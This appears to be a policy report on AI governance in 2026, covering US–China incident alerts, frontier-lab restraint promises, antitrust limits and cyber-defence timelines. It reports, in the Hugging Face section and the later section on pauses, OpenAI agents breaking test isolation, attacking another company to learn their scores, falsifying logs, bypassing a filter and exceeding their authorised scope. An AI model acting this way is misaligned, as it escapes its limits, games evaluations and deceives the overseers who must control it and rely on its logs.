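Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents.

American law does this only in part. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Most of the law's definitions involve death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so a company could argue that a break-in that hurt nobody doesn't count. The report also goes to the state government, while the official responsible for talking to China works at the federal Treasury.

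The two governments would then need a threshold for alerting each other. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the same thing had happened to a Chinese ministry, Triolo's threshold would have required an alert, but Chan's probably would not.

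Triolo's threshold seems better for preventing a war. A Chinese scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A quiet break-in at a defence ministry could cause that mistake even if it damaged nothing. Officials might quickly recognise a broken hospital system, by contrast, as an accident. A low threshold would produce more alerts, but engineers could handle the minor ones and pass only the worst to their leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly.

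Those engineers would have to be on duty at all hours and know whom to call at each AI company. Triolo suggests housing them in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

The channel would also have to protect secrets. An American alert that explained how an agent broke into a Chinese network would reveal to Beijing a software flaw that American networks might share, and something about what the newest American models can do. A first message could leave most of this out and give the time, the addresses of the attacking computers, the systems affected, and whether the developer had stopped the agents. Chan likewise expects cooperation to begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

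The two countries also need a rule for what happens next. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that they lack a common understanding of how to respond to an incident. The sender might promise to shut the agents down and explain the cause within a week, while the recipient held off retaliating. An attacker could exploit this by calling its attack an accident to buy time, so the recipient should have to wait only if the intrusion has actually stopped.

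### The attack on Hugging Face as a test

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved two American companies, so Washington had nobody abroad to warn. But it gives a good idea of how a US–China incident channel would perform. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test scored them. They also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, VOA reports.

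If the victim had been a Chinese company, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks. They might well have suspected an American intelligence agency, and could hardly have guessed that the intruders wanted to know their own grades.

The dates below come from OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and from press coverage of the reports published in August.

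| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the channel could have carried if the victim had been Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | A question from Beijing, if the victim noticed in time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | A question from Beijing at the latest |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | An American alert the same day |
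| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports | A full explanation |

The American alert would have been due on 20 July, when OpenAI thought its agents were probably responsible. Waiting for a full investigation would have delayed it by another 37 days. Under California's ordinary deadline, if the law applied, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August.

But even an alert sent without delay would have reached Beijing a week after the attack ended. A channel used only to disclose attacks from one's own country would therefore have carried nothing during the attack. The victim's government also needs to be able to ask whether an attack came from the other country's AI companies, and to get an answer within hours. To answer that quickly, Washington would need the power to make the companies search their records at once.

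A channel can also make silence more alarming. Suppose Beijing sees a 20% chance that an attack is deliberate and an 80% chance that it is an accident. It expects that within a few days Washington would send an alert after 80% of accidents, and a false alert after 40% of deliberate attacks to pass them off as accidents. An alert would then lower Beijing's estimate of a deliberate attack to 11%, but silence would raise it to 43%. In July, Washington would have been silent only because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report.

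If Beijing understood how slowly developers notice such accidents, and expected an alert after only 30% of them, silence would leave its estimate at about 18%. But an alert would no longer reassure it, because in this example a guilty government would be more likely to send one than an innocent one. So the channel depends on companies being able to detect what their agents are doing.

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe an American official who said that a company had lost control of its agents, because a false explanation would sound the same as a true one. Records that matched the victim's own would help, and so would an investigation by outsiders. METR's report offers a partial model for such an investigation, though China might want investigators from a third country.

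### Hotlines and rules at sea

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter link that operators tested every hour. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were going to the ship's aid and had no other purpose. An AI alert would serve the same function, but Johnson knew where his aircraft were, and the sender of an AI alert might not yet know what its systems had done. OpenAI took nine days to find out what its agents had done.

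A less famous agreement from 1971 is a closer precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. The agreement therefore set a threshold for notification and a rule for what to do next, both of which the AI channel lacks. It was also much easier to write than an AI equivalent would be, because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was and which government owned it.

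The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 addressed harassment between US and Soviet warships and aircraft. It banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and it required officers from the two navies to meet every year to review incidents. It did not limit the size of either navy. The meetings continued through the tense early 1980s, partly because both navies wanted to avoid collisions. An AI version might require developers to test hacking agents only on computers cut off from the internet, and have engineers meet every year to review any cases in which an agent escaped.

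China and the United States signed a similar agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in 1998, but it has been less dependable. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The telephone lines have failed too. In 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing. In 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

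Beijing does this partly for strategic reasons. Chinese officers have long complained that safety rules make it less risky for American ships and aircraft to patrol close to China, which implies that some danger is useful because it discourages patrols. This reasoning doesn't apply well to AI accidents. A runaway American agent could damage Chinese networks, and China would want to be warned about it even when relations were bad.

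Contacts between the United States and China have improved recently. Their armed forces held crisis-communication talks in Washington in early November 2026 and maritime talks in Shanghai during the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on the maritime agreement to recommend a standing dialogue on AI with regular meetings and a narrow scope. They think such talks last when both sides get something practical from them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) called their essay *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, presumably because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer the telephone.

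### Does China have to catch up first?

*Before parity* argues that a credible conversation about governing and controlling AI will be impossible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. China Books Review published it in the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The essay compares China to the Soviet Union in the early nuclear age. In 1946 Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy that would have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb while the United States still had some. The superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China has long refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons for a similar reason. However, Bessent reported a "very robust discussion" of the subject in Shenzhen, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed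 humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Pride and suspicion could strengthen China's reluctance. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese commentators who thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing the race. If China's government believed this, it would expect better terms if it waited.

The leader has its own reason to refuse a limit. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit today would end the US lead and might also keep China from catching up. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

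But some nuclear agreements came before parity. In 1963 the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two governments set up the hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The test ban constrained their weapons programs, and each country could check most of it from afar.

Many of the people who favour small steps are Chinese. The scholar quoted by AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests joint exercises, shared terminology, technical talks on testing and a way to communicate about incidents. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would start with nonstate actors and measures to reduce cyber incidents involving AI. *Before parity* calls for agreement on some principles before China catches up. These include leaving civilian infrastructure alone and giving defenders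 time to prepare when a much more capable model appears.

The two views are compatible if they apply to different kinds of agreement. China can accept a warning system while it is behind, because a warning doesn't freeze either country's position, and it agreed to this one. The parity argument has more force for limits on training. American chip controls are meant to keep China from catching up, so if they succeed, they may also delay an agreement on those limits, which would make a Chinese attack less likely. *Before parity* warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage.

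## Reciprocal commitments by AI companies in 2026

The leading AI companies face a smaller version of the problem between the United States and China. Each could slow down to make its systems safer, but it would fall behind if its rivals didn't slow down too. Several of the companies made public promises in 2026, which are a small test of restraint between rivals.

| Promise | Did it depend on others? | Who could check it? | Result by December 2026 |
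|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would delay its most capable models in some circumstances (February) | Yes, on competitors' progress or safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | The July version of the policy kept an appendix on competitors |
| Employees asked for tools to slow AI down (July) | Yes, on governments | Nobody, since they promised no slowdown | President Trump refused to slow AI down |
| Anthropic would admit outside evaluators (September) | No | The evaluators | A team from METR started in October |
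| OpenAI would do the same (September) | It followed Anthropic's promise but set no conditions | The evaluators | OpenAI was still finalising contracts in October |
| Six companies would accept audits (September) | No | Auditors the companies choose | The accord had no legal force |

### Anthropic's conditional pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with promises that depend on competitors.

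The main promises concern "highly capable" models. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, it will delay development in two situations:

- Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
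- Anthropic has "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models, or about to have them, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained". It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

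These conditions leave out what may be the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and one is careless. Anthropic's reason is that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the reasoning of an assurance game, but Anthropic wants more assurance than the earlier example required. There, a country did better to hold back once it thought its rival was two-thirds likely to do so, whereas Anthropic wants strong evidence about every serious competitor. If it had four, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be 41%.

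GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could trigger expensive precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. An agreement between states that relied on each country's own tests would have the same weakness.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A LessWrong commenter replied that Anthropic could have stated the condition openly from the start. Both points seem fair. The new policy also acknowledges that Anthropic made the change before the situation it feared had arisen. This suggests that when a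 company can rewrite its own promise, the promise may weaken as the time to keep it approaches.

Outside reviewers will see some of Anthropic's risk reports with few redactions, but the company itself judges whether it has a significant lead. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that an April revision clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the appendix on competitors in its contents.

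### Two calls to slow down together

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter said that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted these methods in case a slowdown became necessary.

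They did not promise to slow down themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they acknowledged no single company could risk doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

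On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

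His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which need not slow a company down. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

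### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Their presence could make a later slowdown easier to trust, because it is probably easier for them to tell whether a company has stopped a training run than whether a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the tests.

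Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 18 September, the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers called for evaluators that have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not meet this condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation.

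The non-profit METR is more independent financially, since it says it takes no money from AI companies, though critics object to its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results.

The companies were less willing to give up control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it would redact only confidential information, and that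 evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals, much as governments fear what weapons inspectors will learn. One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to judge whether two companies were keeping the same promise.

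OpenAI's own commitment had a difficult start. In October it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still finalising contracts with its assessors.

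### Pauses that did not depend on rivals

Both companies also paused some of their work that summer and autumn, but not as part of a bargain. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

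In late September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models and their use of tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

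None of these decisions depended on a rival doing the same. Each company faced a danger from its own systems that could lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Pausing for a few weeks may have been the better choice for each company whatever its competitors did, so the pauses are not evidence of mutual restraint.

A company that is ahead can sometimes pause alone and stay ahead. If a company is three months ahead and pauses for two weeks, it keeps most of its lead. If it pauses for six months while a rival continues at the same speed, it ends up three months behind. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone therefore applies mainly to long pauses.

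### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems;
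- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires it to publish an auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and a narrow test.

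Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* explains. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, likewise found no new regulatory requirements. A company could openly abandon the accord without facing a penalty under it, though lying to the public about following it might break existing consumer protection law.

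### The case against a joint slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Nvidia's Jensen Huang took a similar view, saying that a company without confidence in a product should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

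The pauses of August and September support them, because companies stopped without a joint agreement. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model in an internal test, so withholding products would not have prevented the attack. A company also has less reason to guard against harm that falls mainly on other people.

Trump rejected a slowdown altogether. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI on the day he signed the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up his terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump's strongest argument is that an American slowdown would help China unless China slowed down too. Amodei (2026) shares some of this concern. In November, he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier,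 Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Beijing was suspicious for the opposite reason. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook" and quotes Global Times calling it an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The accusation has some basis, since Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, and he wants to keep export controls on China. Beijing still agreed to an AI dialogue with Washington that September, so it seems to have objected more to the terms than to discussing the risks.

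American critics had a similar suspicion about Anthropic. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company in the lead can be sincere about the danger and still gain from a limit that keeps every company in its current position.

### The antitrust problem

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own research, but competitors that agreed to train smaller models or delay releases would be jointly limiting output and innovation. Executives can be imprisoned for serious violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

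Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and said that any exception on those grounds had to come from Congress. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. An AI slowdown would aim to reduce harm rather than prolong it, but like the carmakers' alleged conspiracy, it would be an agreement not to outdo each other in research.

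It is legally safer for companies to develop common safety standards, especially if each decides for itself how fast to work, or to lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. But the executive branch would have to support such an agreement, so Trump's opposition makes a joint slowdown harder even for companies that want one.

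A law could also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that such rules would favour large companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply. Exempting small developers would answer much of this objection, if the limits still covered anyone training the most capable models.

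### Companies and states

Like the companies, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk and exchange warnings before accepting any limit on development. The companies' experience suggests that promises to admit inspectors can spread quickly, but that negotiators should settle what the inspectors may see and publish before anyone depends on them. It also suggests that a leader who calls for restraint will have to offer the others more than a permanent place behind it.

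A government could require all the companies under it to slow down and punish those that cheated. No authority could do the same to the United States and China, although no antitrust law stops them from agreeing. A company that falls behind may lose its investors' money, while a government that falls behind may fear for its country's survival and can respond with force. States therefore have more to gain from an agreement than companies do, and more to lose if the other side breaks it.

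Trust is also easier to build between companies in the same country. Employees of rival companies signed the same letter, and METR has looked into incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to think of an investigator that the US and Chinese governments would both let into their military AI laboratories.

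## Preparing society for harmful uses of AI

Even if governments and companies control advanced AI carefully, some criminals, terrorists and hostile states will probably get hold of it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect controls on developers to become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want societies to adapt as well, by reducing the harm an AI system does once people have it.

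They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to shut down a power grid. Avoidance would make them less likely to try, for example by having countries help each other prosecute hackers. Defence would make the attack less likely to succeed, perhaps by having engineers use AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software beforehand. Remedy would limit the damage from a successful attack, with backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid.

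Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to keep adapting in these ways its resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

### Can resilience make up for coming second?

Countries usually treat resilience as a matter of safety. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that it could also help them compete. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In complicated systems whose parts depend closely on each other, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees, so some accidents are inevitable. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many more of them. A country's long-run success then depends on how much of AI's benefit is left after subtracting the damage.

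Suppose the first country to get advanced AI gains 100 a year from it but loses 90 to accidents and misuse, which leaves 10. A second country gets the same technology two years later, but its losses are 5% lower, so it keeps 14.5 a year. Its total gains overtake the first country's about six and a half years after the first country got the technology. If leaders believed this, coming second would look less like defeat, and they would have less reason to attack a rival that was ahead.

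But the result depends heavily on AI doing great damage. If the first country lost only 10 a year, the same 5% advantage would take more than 350 years to make up for the late start. The argument also assumes that the leader doesn't use those two years to dominate everyone else. Jackson gives good reasons to invest in resilience, but they are unlikely to reassure a government that fears a rival's decisive strategic advantage.

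His practical suggestions don't depend on that argument. Companies could limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, restrict its access to other systems and keep a way to shut it off. Infrastructure operators could keep manual controls, and data centres could learn to isolate one customer's misbehaving system without shutting down other customers' systems. But a company gains less from protecting itself if careless suppliers can still pass their problems on to it, so companies or governments may have to organise protection together. Scholars noticed the same difficulty after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

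### Giving defenders a head start

Cybersecurity has been the main test of whether defenders can adapt in time. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users before everyone else. The purpose is to give society time to adapt, although Bernardi and colleagues classify staged release as a control on who has the technology.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models attack computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI gives each model ten attempts, and a full-length attempt costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with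 Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. No one defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes the attack might still fail against a well-guarded company.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

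Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could look for flaws in important software. These organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including energy, water and healthcare organisations (The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*).

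OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. When it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, selected organisations got the model first, but OpenAI planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, so the restriction depends on how reliably the model refuses them.

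### What the defenders found and repaired

Companies with their own security staff made quick progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them as serious.

Open-source software was harder, because its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and by late May had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

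The backlog has since grown. The figures below come from Anthropic's public records, as analysed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| Stage | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entered in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
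| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks this looks like a "staggering failure". The ledger probably makes it look worse than it is, because it began with the open-source scan and so seems to leave out repairs that companies such as Mozilla made to their own products. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as are marked as fixed in the ledger. But between early September and early November, Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by almost 12,000, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. Taken literally, that rate means it would take about 50 years to clear the reports already with maintainers.

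Many of these reports may not matter much. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports he assessed and confirmed six low-severity flaws. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small share of published flaws. Defenders therefore don't need to fix every flaw, but someone still has to work out which ones are dangerous. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them.

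Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that defenders fixed the others in time, or that attackers didn't yet have a model as good as Mythos.

Restricting access had drawbacks too. Confidentiality terms limited what Anthropic's partners could tell others about the flaws they found until Anthropic relaxed the terms in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Organisations outside the programme couldn't use the model to check their own systems, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating access in June. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells a product that protects customers against the kind of attack Mythos makes possible.

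Open models can help those left out. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also quotes a critic who thinks this benefit is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

### How much time do defenders have?

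Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get a model that is about as good as the defenders' and will do what they ask. An open-weight model is the obvious candidate, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it after release.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. In July, AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate of six to seven months.

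These averages may not apply to an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a later open model, Kimi K3, did better but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test. Kimi K3 also helped the testers develop attacks without refusing.

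Suppose defenders get a model three months before its public release, and an equally capable open model appears four months after that release. The defenders then have seven months to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them.

Installing the fixes alone could use up half of that. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to have used and 107 days for others. The second figure fits better here because defenders are trying to fix flaws before anyone attacks. That leaves 103 days to find the flaws and write the fixes. At two weeks each, a maintainer working on one serious flaw at a time could fix seven.

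The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Early access | Lag after public release | Total time | Left after 107 days for installation | Serious flaws one maintainer could fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months | 300 days | 193 days | 13 |
| 3 months | 4 months | 210 days | 103 days | 7 |
| None | 4 months | 120 days | 13 days | 0 |

The last row may also describe some restricted releases. Competitors can start trying to match a model as soon as they hear about it, even before its public release. If the four months start at the first announcement, early access does not extend them.

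The 107 days is only a median, so even in the better cases half of all organisations would still be exposed when the attackers caught up. Some are much faster, such as customers of the security company Synack, who took 38 days on average in 2025, down from 63 the year before (Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026)). But Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that public bodies in another company's data resolved only 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days. Public bodies often have old systems that they can't easily take offline, and the security team may need another department or a supplier to make the repair. Seven months could be enough for a well-run bank but far too little for a city's water department.

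Publishing a fix also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Among serious flaws that attackers did use, the security company Rapid7 measured an average of three days between disclosure and the first attack (Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026)). An organisation that takes 107 days to install a fix could therefore be in more danger after the fix is published than before. Automatic updates would help, especially if developers released them at the same time as the repaired code.

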